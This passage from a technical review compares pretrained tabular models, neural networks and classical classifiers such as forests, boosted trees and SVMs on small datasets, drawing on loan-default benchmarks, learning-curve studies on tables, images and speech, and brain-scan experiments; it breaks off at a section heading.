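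Most of these figures come from the models' developers and from datasets larger than those at issue here. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, has a separate category for tables with 100 to 1,000 training rows. Pretrained models outperformed tuned boosted trees and tuned networks trained from scratch in that category too.

### Predicting loan defaults

Baesens and colleagues, a group of credit-risk researchers, compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of borrowers, where the task is to predict who will default. The datasets range from 1,000 to 532,428 rows, and only five have fewer than 10,000. The pretrained models ran with default settings. The boosted trees and the networks trained from scratch each got 20 rounds of tuning. These are some of the average AUCs:

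| Method | Pretraining data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | artificial tables | 0.7644 |
| TabICLv2 | artificial tables | 0.7597 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | artificial tables | 0.7572 |
| CatBoost | none | 0.7496 |
| TabDPT | real tables | 0.7493 |
| MLP | none | 0.7399 |
| TabPFN, 2025 version | artificial tables | 0.7395 |
| Real-TabPFN | artificial, then real tables | 0.7393 |
| Random forest | none | 0.7385 |
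| Logistic regression | none | 0.7147 |
| SVM | none | 0.7092 |
| TabPFN, 2022 version | artificial tables | 0.7031 |

TabPFN-3 narrowly beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets. In a statistical comparison that treated differences within 0.01 as equivalent, TabPFN-3 had a 57% probability of being better and a 43% probability of being equivalent. The older versions of TabPFN did poorly, perhaps because most of these datasets are far larger than the ones their developers designed them for. The MLP performed as well as the random forest, so it showed no disadvantage on tables of mostly this size.

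A second task is to predict what share of a defaulted loan the bank will lose. Its datasets are smaller, and the old ranking partly returns. Averaged over seven datasets, TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49%, the forest 42%, the MLP 39% and the SVM 30%.

TabPFN-3's advantage over CatBoost shrank on larger datasets, as the Bayesian reading predicts. Baesens and colleagues measured the advantage as a percentage of CatBoost's AUC and found that it fell by about 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in rows. It was 4.4% on a dataset of 1,225 borrowers and 0.2% on one of 80,000, and CatBoost won only on a dataset of 307,511. But the largest advantage, 5.9%, came on a dataset of 100,000 rows. The trend is only suggestive, because there were just 14 datasets and they differ in many other ways.

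A second experiment tested the effect of sample size within the same datasets, by cutting nine large ones down to smaller and smaller samples. At 750 borrowers, TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. At 30,000 borrowers, TabPFN-3 reached 0.763 and CatBoost 0.754, so TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost fell from 0.023 to 0.009. This is better evidence that prior knowledge matters most when data are scarce, but the experiment did not include a forest, an SVM or a network trained from scratch.

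AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, which would matter to a bank that sets aside money for losses. CatBoost overestimated it by a similar amount on average. Baesens and colleagues list the artificial tables among the possible causes of TabPFN-3's error but don't settle on one.

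### Where the borrowed knowledge fails

TabPFN's training assumes that the rows with hidden labels come from the same source as the rows with visible ones. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID). Many real tasks don't meet this assumption. For example, a model trained on patients from five hospitals may have to predict for a sixth, where the equipment and the patients differ. *Beyond IID* simulated this situation by keeping all the rows of a group, such as a hospital, in either the training data or the test data. It also included tasks in which the test rows come from a later period than the training rows.

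Tuned boosted trees and networks trained from scratch beat the pretrained models on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. The pretrained models also trailed on data split by time, but mainly because those tables tend to be large. When all these properties were analyzed together, only size and grouping made a significant difference. The result for grouped data is less certain, because TabPFN-2.6, one of the pretrained models, improved substantially when the researchers left out their own special processing of the group labels. The team is unlikely to have been biased against pretrained models, since it included developers of TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 and several people affiliated with Prior Labs.

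Pretraining also helps only if the artificial tables resemble the real one. Mitra, another model pretrained on artificial tables, came last of 27 methods at predicting loan losses and explained only 17% of the variation. Hollmann and colleagues themselves expect CatBoost and similar methods to do better than TabPFN on regression problems with very jagged patterns. *Seldon TFM family* reports that only three of the tested models could learn to tell whether the number of ones in eight columns is odd or even. Such a rule would rarely appear in tables generated from random causal graphs.

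Models pretrained on real tables may already have been trained on the data used to test them. Real-TabPFN continues TabPFN's pretraining on 71 real tables, and TabDPT was pretrained on 123. Baesens and colleagues compared both lists with their own datasets and found one overlap for Real-TabPFN and two for TabDPT. Both models' developers had removed only duplicates of their own test datasets. Neither model did especially well on the loan data. TabPFN-3 was pretrained only on artificial tables, so overlap cannot explain its lead. Even without overlap, developers can fit a model to popular benchmarks indirectly by keeping whichever design scores best on them. Qu and colleagues say that they designed their table generator mostly without such feedback, partly to avoid this.

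### What an ordinary network can represent

TabPFN's success doesn't show whether a plain MLP could represent a good solution for a small dataset, even if training fails to find it. Reinders and Rosenhahn (2019) addressed this question in *Neural Random Forest Imitation* by training networks to copy random forests.

Their method first trains a forest on the few real examples, then runs its trees in reverse to generate new examples. For instance, the heart-disease tree classifies patients as sick if they are over 59.5 or have a cholesterol above 265. To generate a sick patient, the program might start with a random age of 50 and a random cholesterol of 210, then pick a leaf labelled "sick". If the leaf lies beyond the age cut, the program replaces 50 with a random age above 59.5, such as 64. It adjusts the same patient to fit several other trees in turn, and the whole forest then votes on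 the final label. The network trains on a continuous stream of these generated patients, each seen only once.

The resulting fully connected networks matched or exceeded the forests' accuracy. Such a network can therefore represent a solution at least as good as the forest's, and any failure to find one from the original examples is a failure of training. Although the supply of invented patients was unlimited, they contained no information about the real world beyond what the forest had extracted from its few examples. The network learned the forest's way of generalising from them.

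For their experiments on image collections, Reinders and Rosenhahn started with ResNet-50, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. They trained it further on half of the classes in each collection and then used it as a feature extractor for the other half. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers taken from one of its layers, and a separate classifier, such as a forest, learned from these lists instead of raw pixels. For CIFAR-10, the new task had five classes with 20 training photographs each. A forest could learn little from the raw pixels of 100 photographs, but its task is much easier if the numbers already represent shapes and textures.

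Reusing a pretrained network in this way is standard practice for images. It makes networks and classical classifiers harder to compare, because the pretrained network supplies the knowledge of images and the forest learns the small task. The pretraining data also differ from TabPFN's. ImageNet contains real photographs, from which a network can learn how objects look, whereas TabPFN's synthetic tables contain no facts about patients or borrowers.

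### More data or better assumptions?

Pretrained networks now beat forests, SVMs and boosted trees on most small tables with IID data, so neural networks are not inherently worse on small datasets. Unlike an MLP, though, TabPFN handles each column separately before combining them, which breaks the rotation invariance that causes the gap according to the second view. But the 2026 experiments described below show that this design is not enough without the right pretraining.

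Supporters of the data-scarcity argument can point out that TabPFN was pretrained on 130 million tables of roughly a thousand rows each, or more than a hundred billion rows in total. On this reading, networks need enormous amounts of data, and pretraining supplied it.

But all those rows came from a program that its authors wrote before looking at any patient, so every regularity in the tables comes from the program. If the Bayesian sum were easy to calculate, a computer could make the same predictions from the program alone, without the artificial tables. Training on the tables puts the program's assumptions into the network's weights, which makes the tables look more like an inductive bias than like evidence.

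The two readings also differ on what should matter most in pretraining, the number of tables or their kind. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, held the number fixed. They trained the same small version of TabPFN several times, each time on 40,000 artificial tables and with the same computing budget, and changed only the program that generated the tables. Their own best programs included a "hybrid" one, which mixes several kinds of mechanism within a single table. The figures are average AUCs on real datasets:

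| Source of the artificial tables | 21 TabArena datasets | 31 OpenML datasets under 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, 2022 version | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Hybrid program | 0.834 | 0.823 |

The network did little better than guessing when it was pretrained on tables from the oldest program, but it was a useful classifier when the tables came from the newest. The number of tables and the architecture were the same, so the difference must come from what the tables were like. Qu and colleagues' results support this. They pretrained TabICLv2 on about 35 million tables, compared with 130 million for the 2025 version of TabPFN, and its performance dropped substantially when they used the older TabICL program instead.

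Still, 40,000 tables is very few by the standards of this field. The 2022 version of TabPFN, trained on millions of tables, reached an AUC of 0.70 on the loan data, so a network can learn far more from its program than Bouadi and colleagues' first row suggests. Their results partly reflect how quickly a network learns from each kind of table. They also found that adding more realistic flaws to the hybrid tables sometimes lowered the scores, and suggested that the network needed more tables to cope with the extra variety. Quantity therefore matters in pretraining because the network has to learn how to draw inferences from a table, while the program determines which inferences it learns to draw.

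Real tables could in principle add facts that no program contains, which would strengthen the scarcity reading. On the loan data, though, Real-TabPFN, which adds training on real tables, scored almost exactly the same as the model it started from. One comparison in one field isn't conclusive, and other researchers have found that real tables do help.

Baesens and colleagues mention another interpretation, closer to the third view. A pretrained network may simply be a predictor whose settings were already tuned on other datasets, so it has a good balance of bias and variance before it is applied to a new one. They add that comparisons between finished models cannot separate these explanations, because the models differ in architecture, training and data preparation all at once.

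The crude version of the data-scarcity argument, which counts parameters, is weak on any of these readings. Some of the models that lead on small tables are very large, but they appear to need little of their size. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the transformer blocks in each of eight pretrained models with a single linear map. Across 171 datasets, the median loss was at most 0.002 in AUC. TabFM at half its depth still beat the other models at full depth, as well as tuned boosted trees. When only one block was kept, the six models that process whole rows lost the most, on average, on monks-2, the artificial dataset that Olson and colleagues' forest had failed to learn. Most real tables seem to need a much simpler calculation than monks-2 does.

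The two readings are easier to reconcile if we treat prior knowledge and data as substitutes, since good assumptions can provide some of the information that more patients would. On Hollmann and colleagues' datasets, TabPFN's assumptions helped it about as much as doubling the number of rows helped its closest rival.

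## Does the gap close as examples are added? Tests on tables, images and sound

The four explanations predict different changes in the gap between networks and classical classifiers when researchers add examples, improve the training or pretrain the network.

| Explanation | More rows | Better training and tuning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | The gap shrinks, then reverses | Averaging and regularisation help, but some gap remains on small datasets | Helps by supplying more examples |
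| Wrong assumptions | The gap shrinks slowly, at a rate that depends on the table | Little change unless the architecture changes too | Helps if it teaches better assumptions |
| Poor training | No particular change | The gap mostly closes, even on small datasets | Not needed |
| Missing prior knowledge | The gap shrinks as data replace the missing knowledge | Little change | Closes the gap, most of all on small datasets |

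Under three of the four explanations, the gap should shrink with more rows, so a shrinking gap does little to show which of them is correct. A gap that stays the same or widens is more informative because it is evidence against the data-scarcity argument.

Comparing small datasets with large ones does not isolate the effect of size, because the datasets usually differ in other ways too. A table of 200 patients may come from one hospital and contain expensive measurements and a diagnosis that doctors dispute, while a table of 200,000 loans may come from a bank's computer system and contain data that is cheap to collect and labels that are not in dispute. If a network does better on the loans, the extra rows may not be the reason.

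A cleaner test is to train on smaller and smaller random samples of one large dataset, so that the columns, the noise and the rule to be learned stay the same. The researcher can also keep a large test set at every training size, which avoids the large standard errors of small test sets. The main danger is that network settings tuned for 8,000 rows may work badly for 80.

### The same tables at different sizes

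Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 72 classification datasets from OpenML, each with between 500 and 100,000 rows. They cut any dataset with more than 10,000 rows down to that number. They then divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Within each training set, they used eight sample sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and starting at five times the number of classes. For a dataset with two classes and 10,000 rows, the sizes would be about 10, 26, 68, 175, 456, 1,185, 3,080 and 8,000.

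The contestants were a random forest of 500 trees and an MLP with one to three hidden layers. To compare tables with different numbers of classes, Xu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c),

where p_o is the share of correct predictions and p_c is the share that chance alone would produce. An accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6 when there are two equally common classes and 0.78 when there are ten.

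Results varied widely from table to table, and on average sample size made little difference to how the two methods compared. Where a difference did appear, it favoured the forest at the larger sizes. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point because it mentions tables alongside the small samples of images and sound on which forests did well. On tables, the forest's lead did not depend on having few rows. Under the data-scarcity argument, the lead should be largest on the smallest samples and then fade.

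The probabilities followed a different pattern from the labels. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% probability of disease turn out to be sick. Forests tended to be better calibrated on small samples, and networks on large ones. This does fit the data-scarcity argument, since a network that overfits a small sample tends to be too confident. A doctor who needs a trustworthy probability might therefore prefer the forest on a small table, even if both methods label the same number of patients correctly.

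The tuning weakens these results. Xu and colleagues chose the settings once for each dataset, using all of its rows, and kept them at every smaller size. This probably hurt the MLP on small samples. But it also gave both methods information that a hospital with 26 patients would not have, which may have helped the MLP more because it had more settings to tune. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Xu and colleagues listed a separate search for settings at each size among their next steps.

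Grinsztajn and colleagues avoided this problem in a comparison at larger sizes. They ran the benchmark twice on 14 tasks, once with 10,000 training rows and once with 50,000, and searched for settings both times. The gap mostly seemed to narrow with 50,000 rows. This is some of the better evidence that extra rows help networks catch up on tables, but the researchers left a rigorous study of the trend to others. The comparison also doesn't directly show what happens on a table of 200 patients.

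The two experiments are compatible if the gap first widens and then narrows. With 20 rows, neither method can learn much beyond the most obvious pattern. With several thousand, a forest can fit jagged patterns and ignore useless columns, as in the rotation experiment, while an MLP still does both poorly. With 50,000, the MLP has enough rows to learn what is built into the forest. The usual chart instead shows deep learning furthest behind on the smallest datasets. No single experiment has followed forests, SVMs and well-tuned MLPs over the whole range, so this explanation remains a guess.

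### Photographs and spoken digits

For images, Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They set up tasks with 3, 8 or 90 classes, drew 45 random combinations of classes for each, and trained on up to 10,000 images. They left the forest at its default settings. They trained three CNNs, with one, two and five convolutional layers, from scratch. They also used ResNet-18, a network pretrained on other photographs, and retrained only its last layer.

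On CIFAR-10, the forest was more accurate than the CNNs with few images, but the CNNs overtook it at about 100. At 10,000 images, ResNet-18 was the most accurate, with the five-layer CNN close behind. These curves resemble the usual chart much more than the curves for tables do.

The crossing point moved, however, when the researchers limited each network's training time to about as long as the forest took to train on 10,000 images. The CNNs then needed about 1,000 images to overtake the forest, ten times as many as before, although the photographs and architectures had not changed. A statement such as "networks need a thousand examples" therefore means little unless the training time is also given. The shift also supports the view that training practice explains much of the gap.

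The validation set may also explain part of the shift. In the version without a time limit, training stopped once the network's error on a validation set had not improved for three passes through the data. Xu and colleagues took the validation images from 30% of the official test set, which comes to about 900 labelled images for a task with three classes. A CNN trained on 100 images thus had nine times as many for deciding when to stop, while the forest did not use them. The time-limited version didn't have this help, so its crossing point may be closer to what someone with only a few hundred images would find.

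The forest's lead also depended on the number of classes. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs from Google's street images, the forest led on small samples when there were three digits to tell apart, but not when there were eight. With the same total number of images, eight classes leave fewer images per class. If a lack of examples were the networks' only problem, they should have done worse against the forest with eight digits than with three.

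The forest was also at a disadvantage unrelated to the number of images. It receives each photograph as 3,072 separate columns, with no information about which pixels are neighbours, whereas a CNN has that information built in. Xu and colleagues point out that if each value really consists of a brightness and two coordinates, the forest gets only a third of the input. The experiment therefore compares two methods that start with different information. The study didn't include an MLP trained on the same pixels, which would have helped separate the effect of convolution from the effect of using a neural network.

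The forest held its lead for longer on sound. The recordings came from a public collection of 3,000, in which six people each say the ten digits 50 times. Xu and colleagues turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment, and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained on up to 480 recordings. The forest was the most accurate at essentially every training-set size when there were eight digits to tell apart, but it and two of the CNNs performed about equally when there were three. Two other ways of turning the sound into pictures gave similar results, except that the best CNNs caught up with the forest by 480 recordings with one of them.

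The CNNs overtook the forest at about 100 photographs but not at 400 recordings, possibly because convolution suits spectrograms less well. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph and still be a cat, but the same shape higher up in a spectrogram is a higher-pitched sound and may belong to a different word. The spoken digits also fill their clips in much the same way each time, so a forest can learn a lot from pixels at fixed positions. The same six speakers also appear in both the training and test recordings. A test recording of one person saying "seven" may closely resemble dozens of training recordings, which makes the task easier than recognising digits spoken by a stranger and favours methods that are good at matching near-copies.

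ResNet-18 did much worse on the recordings than any other classifier. Xu and colleagues suggest that there were too few recordings to train all the parameters of such a complex network. But if they retrained only the last layer, as they had for the photographs, very few parameters needed training. More likely, features learned from photographs of objects are of little use for pictures of sound. The same pretrained network came first on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 images and last on speech, which is consistent with the missing-knowledge view if pretraining gave it useful knowledge for photographs but not for speech.

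### Small tables compared with larger ones

Comparisons between datasets are less controlled than learning curves, but they cover far more tables. McElfresh and colleagues tested 19 methods on 176 classification datasets, which had between 32 and about a million rows, with a median of 2,218. They split each dataset into training and test data in ten ways and tried up to 30 settings for each method, training more than half a million models in total.

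Some methods ran out of memory or time on the bigger datasets, so the main ranking covers 98 datasets on which nearly every method worked. A separate ranking covers the 57 datasets with at most 1,250 rows. The study's wording suggests that all 57 are among the 98. If so, the average ranks on the other 41 can be calculated from the two rankings. For example, the weaker of the two plain MLPs has an average rank of 12.00 on the 98 datasets and 11.49 on the 57, where lower is better, so its average on the other 41 is (98 × 12.00 − 57 × 11.49) / 41 = 12.7.

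| Method | 57 datasets, up to 1,250 rows | 98 datasets, all sizes | Other 41 datasets (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.37 | 5.50 | 5.7 |
| ResNet | 6.75 | 7.65 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 7.65 | 8.26 | 9.1 |
| XGBoost | 8.30 | 6.87 | 4.9 |
| SVM | 9.54 | 9.09 | 8.5 |
| MLP, stronger version | 9.77 | 9.85 | 10.0 |
| LightGBM | 10.00 | 8.46 | 6.3 |
| MLP, weaker version | 11.49 | 12.00 | 12.7 |

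The weaker MLP ranks 3.8 places behind the forest on the small datasets and 3.7 behind on all 98. The small datasets make up more than half of the 98, which would hide some of any change, but the gap on the other 41 is still 3.6. The stronger MLP does get closer to the forest, from 2.1 places behind to 0.9. Some of this narrowing comes from the ranking method, because XGBoost ranks between the two on the small datasets but ahead of both on the larger ones, where it no longer separates them.

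The networks do worse relative to the SVM on larger datasets. The ResNet ranks 2.8 places above the SVM on the small datasets but 0.4 below it on the others, and the weaker MLP drops from about 2 places below the SVM to more than 4. Nothing in the data-scarcity argument would lead us to expect this. The 78 missing datasets might change this result, since they presumably include many of the largest.

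The choice of score can also reverse the order of forests and ResNets, even when the experiment is nearly the same. Accuracy measures only whether the label is right, whereas log loss also penalises confident mistakes. When McElfresh and colleagues ranked the methods by log loss on 98 datasets, the forest dropped to 10.6, behind the SVM and the ResNet at 8.3. The stronger MLP was at 11.7, about one place behind the forest.

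In one ranking, McElfresh and colleagues gave a rough measure of how much tuning helps by entering the default and tuned versions of each method separately. Tuning improved the stronger MLP's rank from 20.1 to 16.3, about level with the untuned forest at 16.2. But it also improved the forest's rank to 13.0, and the SVM gained most, moving from 19.6 to 14.2. A search of 30 settings therefore helped the MLP a good deal but didn't close the gap, because the classical methods improved too. The search covered little of what Kadra and colleagues tried with their 13 regularisers, so it is a weak test of the view that poor training explains the gap.

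McElfresh and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that correlate with one kind of method doing better. Boosted trees did relatively better on datasets with more rows, and XGBoost was the best of all 19 methods on the seven largest. The correlations between the number of rows and the performance of XGBoost and LightGBM were modest, with magnitudes of around 0.2 to 0.35. Boosted trees also did relatively better on what they call irregular datasets, where some columns are heavily skewed or have extreme values and others don't.

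Irregular columns might favour trees because trees are less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose the heart table had a column for hospital charges, in which most patients owe a few hundred dollars and one owes a million. A tree's cut depends only on the order of the patients, so it would divide them the same way if the largest charge were a thousand dollars. An MLP multiplies each value by a weight, so one enormous input can dominate the sum. RealMLP squeezes extreme values to reduce this problem. The finding therefore fits the view that the assumptions built into networks are wrong for tables, but it also suggests that better data preparation would remove some of the difference.

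### A larger benchmark with the opposite result

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, reached a different conclusion about dataset size. They gathered 8,558 datasets from OpenML, UCI and the competition site Kaggle, and kept 3,030 after removing duplicates and tasks that were too easy or too hard. They ran three boosted-tree programs, four networks trained from scratch and the 2025 version of TabPFN. The benchmark has no random forest or SVM, so it tests the data-scarcity argument only indirectly.

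The pretrained TabPFN can handle only tables of limited size, and 1,815 of the datasets were within its limits. Each of the three families was best on about a third of these: TabPFN on 34.5%, the networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. The researchers then compared the datasets that each family had won.

| Best family | Average rows | Share of columns that are categories | Average skewness of the columns |
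|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained from scratch | 8,260 | 57% | 0.65 |
| Boosted trees | 6,144 | 44% | 0.80 |
| TabPFN | 2,773 | 37% | 0.63 |

Jiang and colleagues agree with McElfresh and colleagues that boosted trees do well on skewed data, but they disagree about table size. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the tables where networks won had more rows on average than those where boosted trees won, and the difference was statistically significant.

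One likely cause is that Jiang and colleagues included RealMLP, which appeared only after the earlier study and does much better than a plain MLP. They also credited each family with its best score on the test data, which favours families with more members. If all eight models were equally good and chance affected each independently, the four networks would win half of the datasets, the three boosted-tree programs 37.5% and TabPFN 12.5%. Compared with these figures, TabPFN's share of wins is impressive and the networks' share is less so.

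The difference in tuning may matter even more. McElfresh and colleagues tried up to 30 settings for each method, whereas Jiang and colleagues used standard settings throughout, with 100 trees for each boosted model. Each tree adds only a fraction of a correction, so 100 may be enough for 500 rows but too few for 10,000. The networks could train for up to 1,000 passes through the data and stopped when their results on a validation set stopped improving, so the length of their training adapted to each table. The fixed number of trees would hold boosted models back most on the larger tables, where the networks won.

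Jiang and colleagues also prepared the data in a way that suits networks. Before giving the data to any model, they replaced the top and bottom 5% of values in each numerical column with the values at those limits, then reshaped the column's distribution. In the hospital charges example, the patient who owes a million would end up with the same charge as everyone else in the top 5%. Trees hardly need this preparation but networks do, so it may have reduced the advantage that boosted trees had on irregular data in the earlier study.

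The two studies also cover different ranges of dataset size. The largest datasets in McElfresh and colleagues' collection contribute to the pattern in favour of boosted trees, but Jiang and colleagues left such datasets out of their comparison because TabPFN could not run on them. Networks could gain on boosted trees between 1,000 and 10,000 rows and lose to them again at half a million, although no study has shown this.

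Finally, both findings are correlations across datasets, so something other than size may be responsible. In the newer benchmark, the tables on which networks won were larger, but they also had more categorical columns. If networks handle categories well and larger tables tend to have more categorical columns, networks would seem to benefit from size even if extra rows did not help them. Jiang and colleagues examined each property on its own, so their analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

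Measurement error adds to the uncertainty on small tables. Each dataset was split only once, with 80% of the rows used for training, so a table of 200 patients leaves 40 for testing, and a single patient can decide which family scores higher. The researchers also used a language model to choose the column to predict in each dataset, because checking thousands by hand would have taken too long. Averaging over 1,815 datasets removes much of this noise but not the biases in favour of one family.

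### How many datasets a ranking needs

Jiang and colleagues had enough datasets to test how much a ranking depends on which ones a study uses. They drew random subsets of different sizes, 20 at each size, and ranked the models on each subset. TabPFN had the best average rank overall. But on subsets of fewer than 50 datasets, the order changed a great deal from one draw to the next, and a network or a boosted-tree program sometimes ranked first.

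Suppose method A beats method B on 55% of all datasets. In a random sample of 40 datasets, there is nearly a one in three chance that A wins on half or fewer. In a sample of 1,000, the chance is less than one in 500. Many of the best-known comparisons use samples closer to 40: Kadra and colleagues used 40 datasets, Grinsztajn and colleagues 45, and Hollmann and colleagues 29 for classification. Careful work on each dataset doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from the choice of datasets.

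The instability affects claims about dataset size even more than claims about which method is best, because a trend is harder to detect than an average. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, looked for such trends in the results on TabArena's 51 datasets. They calculated hundreds of properties for each dataset, including its number of rows, and checked whether any was associated with a larger or smaller gap between networks and tree-based models.

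When a researcher tests hundreds of properties, some will appear related to the gap by chance. Testing 200 irrelevant ones at the usual 5% level would produce about ten significant results. Herre and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests, and no property remained significant, including size. They also tried to predict which family would win on a dataset the analysis had not yet used, but did not do meaningfully better than always naming the family that usually wins. They add that the patterns of size and irregularity in earlier benchmarks disappear under better testing procedures, citing 2025 work by Tschalzev and colleagues.

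This is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that size is irrelevant. With 51 datasets, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to reach significance in a single test. Correcting for hundreds of tests raises that threshold to roughly 0.5, which is higher than the correlations with size that McElfresh and colleagues reported. Herre and colleagues say that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a stable pattern. Studies at present either tune models carefully on a few datasets or barely tune them on thousands, so none combines careful tuning with a large number of datasets.

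### Networks against additive models

A review of applied research approaches the question from another side, by comparing networks with a method that is much less flexible than a forest. A generalised additive model predicts by adding up one smooth curve per column:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k).

For the heart table, the model would have separate curves for age, blood pressure and cholesterol. It can learn that risk rises steeply after 60, but it cannot learn that cholesterol matters more in older patients unless someone adds a special term. If networks fail on small datasets because they are too flexible, this model should outperform them there and do worse than them on large datasets.

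Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected 143 published papers that had tried both methods on the same real data, 430 datasets in total. Most came from environmental science and engineering. The median dataset had 1,400 rows. For each dataset they calculated the ratio of the two methods' errors. With AUC, for instance, they took

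log[(1 − AUC of the additive model) / (1 − AUC of the network)],

which is positive when the network is better. They then used regression to relate this number to the size of the dataset, the year of publication and other properties, allowing for the fact that results from the same paper tend to resemble one another.

Neither additive models nor neural networks were better overall. The AUC results, which cover 111 datasets from 37 papers, showed a pattern like the one the data-scarcity argument predicts. In the older papers, additive models did better on datasets of up to 350 rows, and networks did better on those with 2,800 or more. Both differences shrank over the years, and neither is statistically significant for recent papers. The other two common measures of error, which the papers used for predicting quantities rather than classes, showed no clear difference between small, medium and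 large datasets.

Even the older pattern is uncertain. Taken at face value, the estimate for 2011 means that moving from a small to a large dataset changed the ratio of errors about sixteenfold in the network's favour, which is hard to believe. The regression included many properties but few papers, so a handful of unusual results could easily distort its estimates.

Most of the networks were also tiny. Only about a third of the datasets came with enough detail to count the network's parameters, and the median count among those was 21, excluding input weights. Of the networks whose depth was reported, 70% had a single hidden layer. These networks are closer to the small MLPs in Fernández-Delgado and colleagues' comparison than to the ones Kadra and colleagues tuned.

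Around 2011, the larger networks in the review did worse against additive models than the smallest ones did, on one measure of error. By 2024 that disadvantage had almost gone. The number of parameters a dataset can support did not change in those years, but training tools and practices did, so the trend fits better with the view that poor training was part of the problem. However, this is only a correlation, and the papers from different years studied different things.

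The results in the review depended most on which paper they came from. After Doohan and colleagues allowed for size, year, field and the other properties, differences between papers accounted for 97% of the remaining variation in the AUC results and 77% for each of the other two measures. Some of that must reflect the data, since one paper's datasets often come from the same source. But it also includes the effects of each research team's choices, such as how long to train the network, how to prepare the columns and how much effort to spend on each method.

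## Tests on brain scans, gene expression and patient records

Medical data often differ greatly from the tables in general benchmarks. A gene-expression study might measure the activity of 20,000 genes in 100 patients, so its table has 200 times as many columns as rows. The labels are often uncertain, since doctors disagree about diagnoses and a person recorded as healthy may fall ill a month later. The measurements also depend on the equipment, because two scanners produce slightly different images of the same brain. *Brain-Age Prediction Using Shallow Machine Learning* describes an entry in a 2019 competition to predict people's ages from brain scans. The team used methods from before deep learning and trained separate models for the different scanning sites to allow for differences between scanners.

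Medical statisticians often measure the size of a study in events per variable, where an event is a patient with the rarer outcome. If 2.5% of 1,000 patients have a disease, there are 25 events, so a table with 15 columns has 1.7 events per variable. The heart table, with three sick patients and three columns, has one. A common rule of thumb for ordinary logistic regression is to have about ten. With 20,000 genes, that would require 200,000 sick patients, so researchers penalise large weights or reduce the number of columns before fitting a model. By this measure, gene-expression studies have too little data for almost every method, including the classical ones.

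### Brain scans as columns of numbers

Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, compared learning curves on brain scans with learning curves on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The scans came from 9,300 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study with about 500,000 volunteers. Each participant had both a structural scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, and a functional scan, which tracks its activity. The main task was to place each person in one of ten groups defined by age and sex. The digits and the clothing also had ten classes each.

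Researchers trained three linear models, three SVMs with different kernels and three neural networks on samples of 100 to 8,000 people. In the main comparison, the models received measurements derived from the scans rather than the scans themselves. These were either 164 measurements of brain regions from structural scans or 1,485 measurements from functional scans of how strongly regions' activity is linked.

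| Data | Model | Accuracy with 100 examples (%) | Accuracy with 1,000 (%) | Further gain by 8,000 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 71.6 | 86.3 | 3.5 |
| Handwritten digits | SVM, Gaussian kernel | 72.6 | 88.2 | 5.6 |
| Structural brain measurements | Logistic regression | 26.0 | 31.8 | 5.0 |
| Structural brain measurements | SVM, Gaussian kernel | 24.9 | 32.1 | 5.3 |

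On the digits, the SVM began to clearly outperform logistic regression after about 1,000 images, and the best convolutional network reached 98.6% accuracy with 8,000 images, about 3 percentage points above the best SVM. On the brain measurements, the linear models, SVMs and networks performed almost equally well at every sample size. Random forests and boosted trees did no better than the linear models. The results were similar when the team predicted age, sex, fluid intelligence, household income or household size separately.

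The networks were never clearly behind, and 8,000 people were not enough to put them ahead. This differs from the usual pattern, in which networks start behind and overtake as the sample grows. The methods were all still improving with more data. Logistic regression gained about 1.7 points with each doubling of the sample, both below and above 1,000 people. The other methods gained about as much, so a shortage of examples was limiting all of them, with no sign that it limited the networks more.

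Schulz and colleagues suspected that noise was hiding the complicated patterns that networks are good at learning. To test this, they compressed the digit images to eight numbers each and added increasing amounts of random noise. The SVMs' lead over the linear models shrank and then disappeared. The learning curves also stopped flattening out, so they looked like those for brain scans.

Noise can do this by changing the best possible rule. Suppose a disease affects only people whose true level of some protein is very low or very high. With an accurate test, the best rule has two cut-offs. With a very inaccurate test, each reading could come from almost any true level, so the two cut-offs blur into a weak trend or disappear. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points whose ideal boundary is U-shaped. As the noise grows, the ideal boundary becomes a straight line, and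 a network could not beat a linear model even with unlimited patients. With less noise, the boundary stays curved, but finding it takes many more patients than it would without noise.

The team can't tell from their data which of these is true of brain scans. They also mention a third possibility, that the kernels and networks they tried have the wrong inductive bias for the patterns in the scans. Convolution, for instance, is less useful when software has already aligned every brain to a standard template, so that a region such as the hippocampus is always in nearly the same place. When the team trained convolutional networks on single slices through the middle of the brain, the networks scored 34.7% to 36.5%, and logistic regression scored 36.1% to 37.6%.

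### Networks that read the whole scan

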